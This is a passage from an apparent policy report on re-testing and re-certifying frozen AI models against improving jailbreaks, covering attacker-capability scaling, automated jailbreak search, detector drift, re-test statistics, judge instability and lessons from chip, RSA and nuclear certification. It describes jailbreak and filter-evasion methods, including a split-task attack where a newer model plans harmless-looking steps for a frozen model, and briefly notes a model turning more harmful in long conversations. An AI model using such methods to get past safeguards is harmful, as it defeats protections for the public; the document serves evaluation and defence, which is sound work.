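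Huang and colleagues ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. The trend was particularly clear within a family, and they take this as a sign of better safety training. A frozen model gets no further safety training, so it remains exposed to every attack that worked on it before, as well as to new ones.

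### The same target against stronger attackers

Panfilov and colleagues tested how well attackers of differing capability could jailbreak the same set of models. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and instructed them to write jailbreaks, in more than 600 pairings with 29 target models. Averaged over the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The experiment did not track attacks over time, but it gives some idea of what a frozen model faces as better models become available to attackers.

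For a single target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's score *a* and the target's score *t*, both written as fractions. The typical relationship was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) − 0.79

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose a frozen model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro. An attacker that scores 50% would succeed on about 9% of requests, one that scores 70% on about 31%, and one that scores 80% on about 54%. The target is identical in all three cases.

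These numbers come from the median curve, and individual targets can be far from it. Four early Llama models held up much better than their scores would predict, probably because of heavier safety training, which fits Davies's view that effort counts for more than capability. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were generally harder to break, whereas AISI found almost no such pattern. One likely reason is that AISI's data came from human attackers, while the strongest targets in the other study faced only attackers weaker than themselves. Either way, greater capability can't be relied on to protect a frozen model, because its score stays the same while attackers get access to better models.

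Automation can also make the search much faster. Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at this as the hundreds of participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, it reached the goal in October.

Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. It ran the system on the same eight questions the bounty hunters had worked on, against three generations of the classifiers, and compared the result with the best human submission for each of the 24 pairs of question and classifier. The automated system did better on 23 pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks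 to months.

This makes a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak less reassuring to a certifier. If hundreds of people search for two months without finding one, that is good evidence that the safeguards withstand human attackers, but an attacker with a comparable automated system could do better in a weekend. Outsiders may not have such a system yet. Anthropic has published how often its system won but not by how much, so nobody can convert the result into a new figure, in hours or dollars, for breaking any one classifier. The speed also helps certifiers, because a two-day search is much easier to repeat than a bounty that takes months.

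### One system attacked at two dates

A re-certifier would learn the most from tests in which skilled attackers tried to break the same system, with the same weights and filters, at two dates. There is little evidence of this kind. Timm and colleagues tested each of their models in only one round. Huang and colleagues arranged their results by model release date and attack publication date, so a reader could follow one model through successive attacks, but they comment only on the trend from older models to newer ones.

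Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, although they studied a jailbreak detector rather than a whole protected model. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month, left it unchanged, and tested it on the prompts from the rest of the year. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

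That is a 27-fold increase, but the detector still caught more than 94% of the jailbreaks at the end. An attacker who tries one popular prompt will probably fail, but one who tries 20 different prompts has a good chance of getting at least one past the detector. A jailbreak that gets past the detector may still fail on the model behind it, so the miss rate isn't the same as an attack success rate.

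The study probably understates how quickly a filter would weaken against determined attackers, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it. About three quarters of the jailbreak prompts came from a simulation that drew on 76 jailbreaks from a sharing website according to how many votes each had at the time. The rise in misses therefore mainly reflects changes in which jailbreaks were popular. People wrote all of the prompts, in the early days of jailbreaking. A certifier can conclude from the study that an unchanged filter gets worse within months, but can't derive a yearly rate to apply to a system in 2026.

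### Frozen weights and updated filters

Piet and colleagues also tested a detector that they retrained every week on new prompts it had labelled itself, without human checking. With both detectors set to block only 0.1% of harmless prompts, the unchanged one missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained one about 0.3%. In their scenario, the model behind the detector stays fixed. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so the refusals built into its weights are often months behind the latest attacks, but a developer can retrain a small detector every week. Weekly retraining works as long as jailbreaks change gradually. A completely new kind of attack could still get through, and the detector would then label it as harmless.

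A certifier therefore has to distinguish the model from the protected system, which also includes the filters, the monitoring and the rules about who gets access. Attackers can get better at defeating the refusals in a frozen model's weights, which can't improve. The protected system can become easier or harder to break, depending on whether its developer keeps up with attackers. Anthropic's bounties covered three generations of classifiers in less than five months, so a result from the first generation was weak evidence about the system that users had by September. Even a new certificate can rest on outdated evidence. For example, Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it uses for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, draws partly on human red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers.

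Developers may also loosen a filter. Anthropic expects to block certain high-risk cybersecurity work on Claude Fable 5, such as penetration testing, only until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. Security professionals do this work every day, so there are good reasons to allow it, but a certificate that identified only the model would not reflect the change.

Updates also depend on the developer finding out about an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers who discover one have no safe and reliable way to report it. A hosted system can therefore stay vulnerable to an attack that outsiders have known about for some time, even if its developer could fix the vulnerability in a day.

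Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) commits the company to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now and to adapting them as attacks change. But the company says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so it is not promising that breaking the safeguards will always take a certain number of hours or dollars. For a hosted model, a certifier can check whether the developer is maintaining its safeguards as promised by looking at how often it updates its filters and how quickly it fixes reported jailbreaks.

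None of this helps once people have downloaded the weights. DeepSeek can still block the old V3.2 jailbreak on its own service, but every copy of V4-Pro on someone else's computer will remain vulnerable to it.

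## Designing the re-test and working out why the score moved

A re-test that uses only today's methods produces a new score but doesn't show why it differs from the old one. Methods may have improved, but the testers may also have used a different judge, or a tool that could look up the answers. If better methods raised the score, they will probably raise the scores of other models from the same period too, whereas if a more lenient judge raised it, the danger may not have changed. To tell these cases apart, a re-tester has to repeat the original test as well as run a better one, which is possible only if the original testers kept what they used.

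### What the original testers need to keep

A full record contains:

- the exact weights, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and the settings they ran under, such as numerical precision, sampling temperature and whether step-by-step reasoning was on;
- a version of the model without safeguards, and a copy of the filters in use at the time;
- the test tasks, plus a reserve of similar tasks that nobody has published or used;
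- the scoring rules, and the judge's identity and instructions, whether the judge was a person or a model;
- the prompts, tools and scaffold code;
- the budget in tokens, hours of computer and staff time, and money, with the number of attempts;
- the attacker the testers had in mind, including skill, money and access;
- the transcript and result of every run on every task.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report much of this, including details such as token limits and sampling settings. But it is a standard for public reports, and a re-tester needs working files because a written description of a scaffold can't be run. Where details could help an attacker, STREAM recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute. That third party could also hold the archive.

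*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a reporting format that includes the prompting set-up with every score. For tests of agents, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, adds the scaffold's design and the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated computer system where the agent works).

Turning a model's reasoning on or off can change its score. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse results as the harmful share rose. A re-tester who doesn't know which setting the original testers used could easily mistake a change of setting for a change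 in the model.

Public documents contain only a small part of such a record. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared how eight developers described their elicitation in tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some methods. The entry was "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

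The three fuller entries would still leave a re-tester with a lot of guesswork. Google reported the number of attempts in its cyber tests (10 to 50) and the length of its runs on machine-learning research tasks. OpenAI reported 12 attempts for capture-the-flag challenges and said it had applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but didn't say which tests used which. A re-tester could copy the attempt counts, but would have to write new prompts and scaffolds without knowing whether they resembled the old ones.

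Reporting has improved a little since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers, Meta joins the three that describe their methods. xAI mentions only that it tested versions with the safeguards removed, and the other four mention nothing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also find that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. They want auditors to have access to confidential records and to state the assumptions behind each finding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly meets these aims, since its signatories agree to give outside evaluators past test results and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

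When no record exists but the weights are public, a re-tester can build a substitute by running methods already published by the certificate's date. The results show what a competent team could have found at the time, although the developer's own team may have found less.

### Choosing the new methods

Nobody keeps an official list of the best current methods, so the re-tester has to put one together. They can start with the leaderboards, code repositories and preprints that Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring. A method that worked on similar tasks is a better choice than one that produced a larger gain on unrelated tasks.

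Bounties turn up jailbreaks that never appear in papers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to get through all five questions in its biological bounty for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so an outside re-tester has to ask the company for their findings. Incident reports, where companies share them, also show the methods criminals use, which may be cruder than the published ones but have worked on real targets.

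It also helps to have two teams choose and develop methods without seeing each other's work. If one team gets 45 tasks out of the model and the other gets 30, the result still depends heavily on who does the testing, and a third team might well get more than 45. Re-testers have an advantage over pre-release testers because a frozen model already on the market has no launch deadline. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before a release was between two and three weeks.

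For at least one run, the testers should fine-tune a copy of the model on the domain of the test, for instance on solved hacking challenges for a hacking test. The result shows how much of the model's ability went unused because of refusals and ordinary prompts. If the model is hosted, the developer can do the fine-tuning for them.

Testers should do all of this development on tasks that are not in the real test. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tells testers to improve their methods on a development set and then run them on the real test. If the model fails a test task for a spurious reason, such as a broken tool, testers may fix the problem and run the task again, but a failure caused by the model's own mistake still counts.

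If a team chooses its elicitation method using the test tasks, the score can rise by luck alone. Suppose the team tries ten equally good methods on the 100 test tasks, each with a true success rate of 40%, and reports the best score. If the methods' errors are independent, that score will average about 47% or 48%. The team should instead choose the method on the development set and keep a log of the methods that failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has the institute's researchers report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

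### Matching the attacker or testing as hard as possible

People disagree about how much the re-tester should spend. One view is that the budget should match a realistic attacker's. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, compares the path to harm to a ladder. Every attacker already has some of the rungs, AI can supply others, and the rest are still missing. This view focuses on whether the model changes a credible path to harm. A high score from a million-dollar test may mean little if the likely attackers have $1,000 and no laboratory.

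Overly strict tests also cause problems. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn that such tests can restrict useful models for no good reason and make people lose trust in evaluations, so that they take a later warning about a real danger less seriously. They recommend starting from the decision the test is meant to inform, then choosing an attacker and agreeing on the danger threshold before anyone sees the results.

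The case for testing as hard as possible is that testers are bad at guessing who will attack and which methods will soon be cheap. A test with a very large budget also stays useful for longer, because it covers methods that attackers can't afford yet. But testers can always spend more, which is why Google DeepMind's researchers found no clear stopping point. The EU's code requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and also matches the capabilities of potential misusers, which leaves the question open because those can be very different budgets when the attacker is poorly equipped.

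The realistic-attacker view works for a re-test only if the re-tester updates the assumptions about what the attacker can do. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computation, all of which can improve without a larger budget. An amateur with $1,000 can afford more attempts as prices fall, and can also download a scaffold that took specialists months to build.

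The best compromise is to run the test at several budgets and report every score. The score at the updated attacker's budget should normally decide the verdict, while the score at the largest affordable budget shows what may become possible later. If the model's weights are public, the score at the largest budget should count for much more, because the developer can't withdraw the model when prices fall. One run should also use the new methods with the original token limit. Otherwise the re-tester can't tell how much of the gain came from better methods rather than from using more tokens.

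### Comparing old and new methods

Suppose the model solved 20 of 100 tasks in the original test. The re-tester runs the original methods again today on the same tasks with the same budget, and the model solves 22. With the best current methods and the same token limit, it solves 45.

If the re-tester has been careful, today's two runs differ only in their methods, so better methods added 45 − 22 = 23 points. Comparing the new run with the original test gives 45 − 20 = 25 points, but that difference also includes the effects of chance and of everything else that has changed since, such as the judge and the software. The extra 2 points have some other cause, most likely chance.

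Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for working out how precise that 23 is. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22 × 0.78/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.065.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 13 points, so the true gain is probably between 10 and 36 points.

This calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same tasks. Suppose the results for each task were as follows:

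| | New methods succeed | New methods fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old methods succeed** | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| **Old methods fail** | 25 | 53 | 78 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

A paired comparison scores each task +1 if only the new methods solved it, −1 if only the old ones did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (25 − 2)/100 = 0.23, the same gain as before. The variance of these scores is 27/100 − 0.23² ≈ 0.217, so the standard error is √(0.217/100) ≈ 0.047 and the interval shrinks to about 9 points either way. It is narrower because some tasks are easy and others hard whichever methods the testers use, and subtracting task by task removes that variation. If success with the old methods were uncorrelated with success with the new ones, the paired interval would also be 13 points either way.

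Repeating each task narrows the interval further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for a set of 164 programming problems. With one unpaired run each, the difference between two typical models has to be 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for comparisons between different models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model tested with two sets of methods.

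Related tasks make a score more uncertain. If ten of the 100 hacking tasks use the same simulated network, one trick may solve all ten, so the test provides less information than 100 unrelated tasks would. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, where groups of questions shared a passage.

The 23 points measure how far methods have advanced, but the safety verdict depends on the 45% score. That score has its own margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model's true success rate with the new methods could be as high as 55%.

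The same design works for a safeguard claim, with old and new attacks in place of old and new elicitation methods. If the developer has updated the filters, the re-tester should try both sets of attacks on both the archived and the current filters. Running only the old attacks on the current filters could make the system look safer than it is, since developers patch against widely known attacks.

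### Chance, altered deployments, judges and leaks

Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, so any difference is noise. Kaplan cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the same version was asked again. In the example, the rise from 20 to 22 is far too small to need an explanation, since the interval around it is about 11 points either way if the runs are independent.

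A re-test that finds no gain needs a further check, so Kaplan also tests the instrument on changes of known size and states how large a change the re-test could have missed. With an interval of 9 points either way, a true gain of 9 points would fail to reach significance about half the time. A finding of no significant change is therefore weak grounds for renewing a certificate.

If the old methods had solved 35 tasks, the re-tester should suspect a change in the deployment before looking at the new methods. Developers can serve a new version under the same model name. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. A provider may also store the weights at lower precision to save money, which can change the answers. For downloaded weights, the re-tester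 can compare the hash and the settings with the record. For a hosted model, the developer has to confirm them, and the old-method run is a rough check on that confirmation.

Changing the judge can change the score even when the model's answers stay the same. Erez, Hofman and colleagues measured this in *When Scanners Lie* (2026) using Garak, a popular program that automatically attacks models and counts the successes. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models to 25 categories of attack. They scored the same responses with Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The choice of judge could shift the reported success rates by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

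Erez and colleagues used a third model to decide which judges were right. It agreed with the language-model judge 89% of the time and with Garak's judges 72% of the time, although Garak's were more accurate in four of the unstable categories. The third model agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, but the human was one of the researchers. Most of the instability came from replacing simple pattern matching with a language model, so switching between two good language-model judges would probably cause less of it.

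The remedy is to rescore the archived transcripts with today's judge. If it counts 22 successes in the original run, where the first judge counted 20, the change of judge accounts for the whole 2-point rise. Using one judge for every run should also help with biases because, as Kaplan argues, an error that affects both runs equally cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

That argument is weaker when the methods have changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of AI judges depends heavily on the combination of attack and target model, partly because some attacks produce distorted text unlike anything in the judges' training. A judge that was reliable on the old outputs may therefore misgrade the new ones. Human experts should grade a random sample from both runs without knowing which methods produced each output. Capture-the-flag challenges and other automatically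 graded tasks mostly avoid this problem.

Leaked tasks are harder to catch, because they can raise the new score without changing the old-method score. A search tool can find a solution posted last month, or the fine-tuning data may contain it. Gekker and colleagues point out that turning off the internet makes a hacking test less realistic, since real attackers are online. A re-tester can instead search the transcripts for visits to pages with solutions, then run both the old and new methods on the reserve tasks. If the new methods add 23 points on the old tasks but only 8 on the reserve tasks, leaks probably explain much of the difference.

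### When the scaffold calls a newer model

Many current scaffolds use more than one model. A newer model might plan an attack, hand individual steps to the frozen model and correct its mistakes. The score then includes work the frozen model didn't do. The newer model may also have been trained on test tasks that leaked after the frozen model was trained.

To find out how much each model contributes, the re-tester has to remove the models one at a time, which is called ablation. STREAM asks developers to report results under different test conditions, but it has no specific rule for helpers. The table shows two invented outcomes that would both produce a headline score of 45.

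| Set-up | Tasks solved, outcome A | Tasks solved, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with the old methods | 22 | 22 |
| Frozen model in every role of the new scaffold | 30 | 30 |
| Frozen model with the newer helper | 45 | 45 |
| Newer helper in every role of the new scaffold | 44 | 18 |

In both outcomes, the frozen model gains 8 points from the scaffold without outside help. An inability claim about the frozen model alone should therefore use the score of 30, while the score of 45 measures what an attacker with both models can do.

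In outcome A, the helper can do almost everything without the frozen model. Withdrawing the frozen model would barely hinder an attacker, so the helper's certificate is the one that needs attention. In outcome B, neither model solves many tasks alone. This could happen if the helper refuses the harmful steps but will draw up a harmless-looking plan, which the frozen model then carries out. The frozen model adds 27 points to what the attacker could do with the helper alone, so its certificate is in serious doubt even though it solves only 30 tasks by itself.

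In outcome B, one more run is useful, with the frozen model replaced by a much weaker model that has no safeguards. If the pair still solves about 45 tasks, the attacker needed only a model that wouldn't refuse, and many other models would have worked equally well. If the score falls to 20, the frozen model's own ability was essential.

Fine-tuning can hide a helper's contribution when a newer model wrote the training examples. After training, the attacker no longer needs the newer model, so the higher score is real for anyone who has the weights. To check whether the ability came mainly from the examples, the re-tester can train a weaker model on the same data. If the weaker model improves to the same level, the frozen model contributed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

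When a test of safeguards uses a newer model to write jailbreaks, that model is part of the attack, so the re-tester has no reason to subtract its contribution. But the re-tester should check that the dangerous information in the answer came from the frozen model. If the newer model put that information in the prompt, the frozen model may only have repeated it.

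## How certificates for chips, cryptography and nuclear weapons are kept current

Certifiers in some older fields already reassess products that haven't changed. The chip in a bank card, an encryption key and a nuclear warhead can all stay the same for years while people find better ways to attack or analyse them. All three fields have rules for reassessment, and an AI certifier can learn at least as much from their mistakes as from their rules.

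### Testing the same chip against newer attacks

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of computer products. A developer hires a licensed laboratory to attack its product, and a certification body, usually a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The certificate states how capable an attacker the laboratory assumed, from AVA_VAN.1 (basic) to AVA_VAN.5 (high). Laboratories score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access to the product that it requires. At the top level, a product passes only if the laboratory finds no workable attack that a highly capable attacker could carry out. An AI certificate that gives only a token limit specifies just one of an attacker's resources.

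European chip evaluators also share a list of attacks, and AI testers have no such list. A working group of certification bodies, laboratories and chip makers maintains it and gives guidance on how to score each attack. Two laboratories that test similar chips in the same year should therefore try roughly the same attacks.

Common Criteria certificates last five years by default. CCRA's *Certificate Validity* (2021), a rule agreed by the countries that recognise each other's certificates, describes this as an administrative period, not a forecast of how long the product will resist attack. Five years was a compromise between what certification bodies and businesses wanted. A certificate can therefore still be valid in its fourth year even if attacks have improved a great deal since the first.

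A developer who wants to extend a certificate can ask for a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against the latest attacks. Under the *Certificate validity* rule of SOG-IS, a group of European certification bodies, a pass extends the certificate by five years. Without a pass, the certificate goes into an archive and is no longer valid. Japan's scheme, run by the government agency IPA, lets developers apply as often as they like. When they apply, they choose whether IPA will publish the report, and if they choose publication, a pass extends the certificate. But nobody has to apply, so a developer who expects to fail can let the certificate run out.

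If the product itself has changed, the developer describes the changes in an impact analysis report under CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021). CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish version of the rules, then allows either certificate maintenance, which suits small changes, or a re-evaluation. Maintenance covers the effects of the changes, so a chip's paperwork can be updated without anyone trying a new attack. AI certifiers could easily make the same mistake by renewing a certificate on the basis of a developer's clean change log.

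### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

In 2024 the security research company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of security chips. The attack exploits a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library that, according to NinjaLab, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

The library produces digital signatures with a scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a secret one-time number *k* and calculates

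*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the owner's private key, *h* is a short fingerprint of the message, and *r*, *s* and *n* are public. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*.

On Infineon's chips, the time needed to calculate *k*⁻¹ depended on secret values. NinjaLab measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during this step and used the measurements to recover the key. It developed the attack on a more open device with a similar chip, then demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attacker needs physical access to the device.

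Better methods only partly explain EUCLEAK, because the evaluators missed a known kind of weakness. Since the 1990s, researchers have exploited calculations whose duration depends on secret data. If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. A shared blind spot is much more likely, since the laboratories worked from the same list of attacks and an evaluator can often reuse earlier results for a component that has already passed. Similarly, ten AI certificates based on one popular scaffold and one collection of jailbreaks provide much less assurance than ten independent tests would.

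Infineon quickly fixed the library. Kondziela, who worked on reproducing the attack at the security company NCC Group, reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older devices remain vulnerable. Germany's certification body had to recertify some affected products, which met its criteria only with updated software, heise online reported in *EUCLEAK*.

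### Ending the use of a key before anyone can break it

Cryptographers often set an end date for a key length many years before anyone can break keys of that length. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers whose product is a much larger number. That larger number never changes, so an RSA key of a given length becomes weaker only because methods improve and computation gets cheaper.

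Researchers measure this progress by factoring a set of published challenge numbers. The public record had been 829 bits since February 2020. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both men used AI coding agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. The software and chips were already available to others, just as the parts of a new scaffold often exist long before someone combines them.

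The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a formula for how hard a number of *b* bits is to factor with the best known method:

security level = [1.923 × (*b* ln 2)^(1/3) × (ln(*b* ln 2))^(2/3) − 4.69] / ln 2.

A level of 74 bits means that an attack takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys, and each extra bit doubles the work. The formula gives 74 bits for RSA-260, the same level that Cook calculated in *New RSA number factored* when news of the record came out.

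| Length of the number | First public factoring | Security level | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | February 2020 | 72 bits | Same |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 74 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 75 bits | 6.7 times |
| 1,024 bits | None by September 2026 | 80 bits | 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | None by September 2026 | 110 bits | 230 billion times |

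Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the September record. Weis said such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips. NIST had stopped allowing federal agencies to make new signatures with them after 2013, when the public record was 768 bits. Its 2020 guidance allowed 2,048-bit keys for new uses through 2030. NIST also distinguishes between protecting new data and handling old data, so an agency may still check an old signature with a key it can no longer use for signing.

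Cryptographers choose these dates partly by looking at the records. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 829-bit record, said that researchers have to keep setting records so that key-size recommendations stay up to date. An AI certifier could similarly make regular attacks on weaker models or filters. A method that starts to work on those gives some warning before it works on the certified system.

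NIST also retires certificates for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that federal agencies use to encrypt data. When FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2 as its standard for these modules, NIST set one end date for every certificate under the old standard. Agencies could use those modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, when the certificates were due to move to a "Historical List". *What Happens on September 21, 2026?* (Gervis, 2025) explains that vendors can't use them to support new federal purchases after that date. Certificates under the new standard run for five years. A module can therefore lose its active status even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The advantage is that NIST doesn't have to convince each vendor that an old test is no longer good enough.

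### Warheads that were less safe in three dimensions

A nuclear warhead contains plutonium surrounded by chemical explosive. In normal use, detonators set off the explosive at the right points almost simultaneously, and the blast squeezes the plutonium until it starts a nuclear explosion. In an accident, such as a fire or a crash, the explosive might go off at a single point. A US standard from 1968 requires that if this happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million, wherever the detonation starts. The warhead's design has to ensure this without any separate safety device. The equivalent requirement for AI is an inability claim that doesn't rely on safeguards.

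No test programme could have confirmed a failure rate as low as one in a million. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*, so testers would need about three million tests without a failure. The United States had conducted 1,030 nuclear tests of all kinds when it stopped in 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Designers therefore also relied on computer models.

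Until the late 1980s, computer models of warheads had only two dimensions. They treated the warhead as symmetrical around an axis, so they couldn't properly simulate an explosion that started off to one side. Then supercomputers became more than 100 times faster and gained memory, and designers could run more realistic calculations in three dimensions. Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the stockpile. They reported in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading, and that the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than previously believed.

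The public version of the report doesn't say which warheads these were. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist von Hippel read the report as hinting that some of them failed the one-point standard, and noted that a report by his colleague Ray Kidder of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pointed to artillery shells. According to Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, three shells, the W48, W79 and W82, did not entirely meet the safety requirements. Shells have to be narrow, which makes it harder to compress the plutonium, so designers start with plutonium that is already closer to a chain reaction. For the W79, a three-dimensional simulation in early 1988 suggested a problem under certain conditions, and nuclear tests in December 1988 and February 1989 confirmed it.

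*Report to Congress* (Kidder, 1991) described the new models as too rudimentary to certify a warhead by themselves. Designers used them to find the point where a detonation was likely to be most dangerous, then carried out a nuclear test with the explosion starting there. AI testers can use FAR.AI's automated search for jailbreaks to guide their tests in the same way.

The government quickly modified the shells already deployed, and in 1990 Kidder wrote that they were now one-point safe. The W82 was still in development, and a 1989 official report, available on the declassified-documents site The Black Vault, records a two-year extension to add a safety device. In September 1991, as the Cold War ended, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the armed forces to store and later destroy the W48 and W79, along with other short-range weapons. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder,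 1991) lists the weapons covered by the order. The government had dismantled the last nuclear artillery shell, a W79, by December 2003, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2003).

Other known dangers lasted much longer. People had warned since 1974 that a fire or crash could set off the SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers. The Air Force kept it on alert aircraft until June 1990, after the concern had become public. The new models played no part in this. The Drell panel was troubled that serious problems had gone unattended for a decade or more, and it partly blamed the safety process, in which officers often reviewed weapons for the service that used them. It recommended red teams that included no one from the weapon's design team and had direct access to senior officials. In a dispute, it wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

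### Signing again every year

Since the end of nuclear testing, the directors of the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have had to assess the stockpile every year. In *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, Mason (2021) describes from experience as head of Los Alamos how each director writes a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council. The letter takes a year of work, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). By law, the two secretaries must send the assessments to the president by 1 February, and the president must send them to Congress by 15 March (PolicyRisk, *Title 10, §6117*).

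The law also provides for two kinds of team to check weapons their members did not design, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. A dual validation team comes from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. It has access to the monitoring and test data for the whole stockpile, and does its own calculations and experiments. Each laboratory also has a red team, with experts from the other two laboratories.

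Warheads age, unlike model weights, and the yearly assessment looks for corrosion and decay as well as design faults. But in the *Report to Congress*, Kidder found that ageing mostly makes a warhead less reliable. Safety problems were generally in the design from the beginning, even when nobody noticed them until long after the weapon entered service. A frozen model's dangerous abilities are likewise present from the beginning, though testers may not find them until later. A yearly signature makes someone responsible for looking again, even if nothing has prompted a review.

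### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI methods change faster than these certification systems were built to handle. A chip certificate can be valid for five years, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's first Olympiad score was out of date within weeks. Certificates for AI models will therefore need much shorter validity periods. Cryptography may be speeding up too. The 829-bit record stood for six and a half years, and then people broke the record twice in 16 days with help from AI agents.

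AI certifiers also have no formula like the one for RSA, so they can't calculate how much harder one model is to jailbreak than another, or how much work remains before someone succeeds. FAR.AI's dollar figures come closest, but they depend on its collection of attacks.

The other fields have not solved measurement either, because the precise-looking figures in all three depend on the methods of their time. The one-in-a-million standard for warheads looked exact, but it depended on models that left out a dimension. Chip evaluators score attacks in points, yet parts of their testing rely on rules of thumb that may miss the best attack. The RSA formula holds only for the best known way of factoring, and a better algorithm would make every row of the table wrong.

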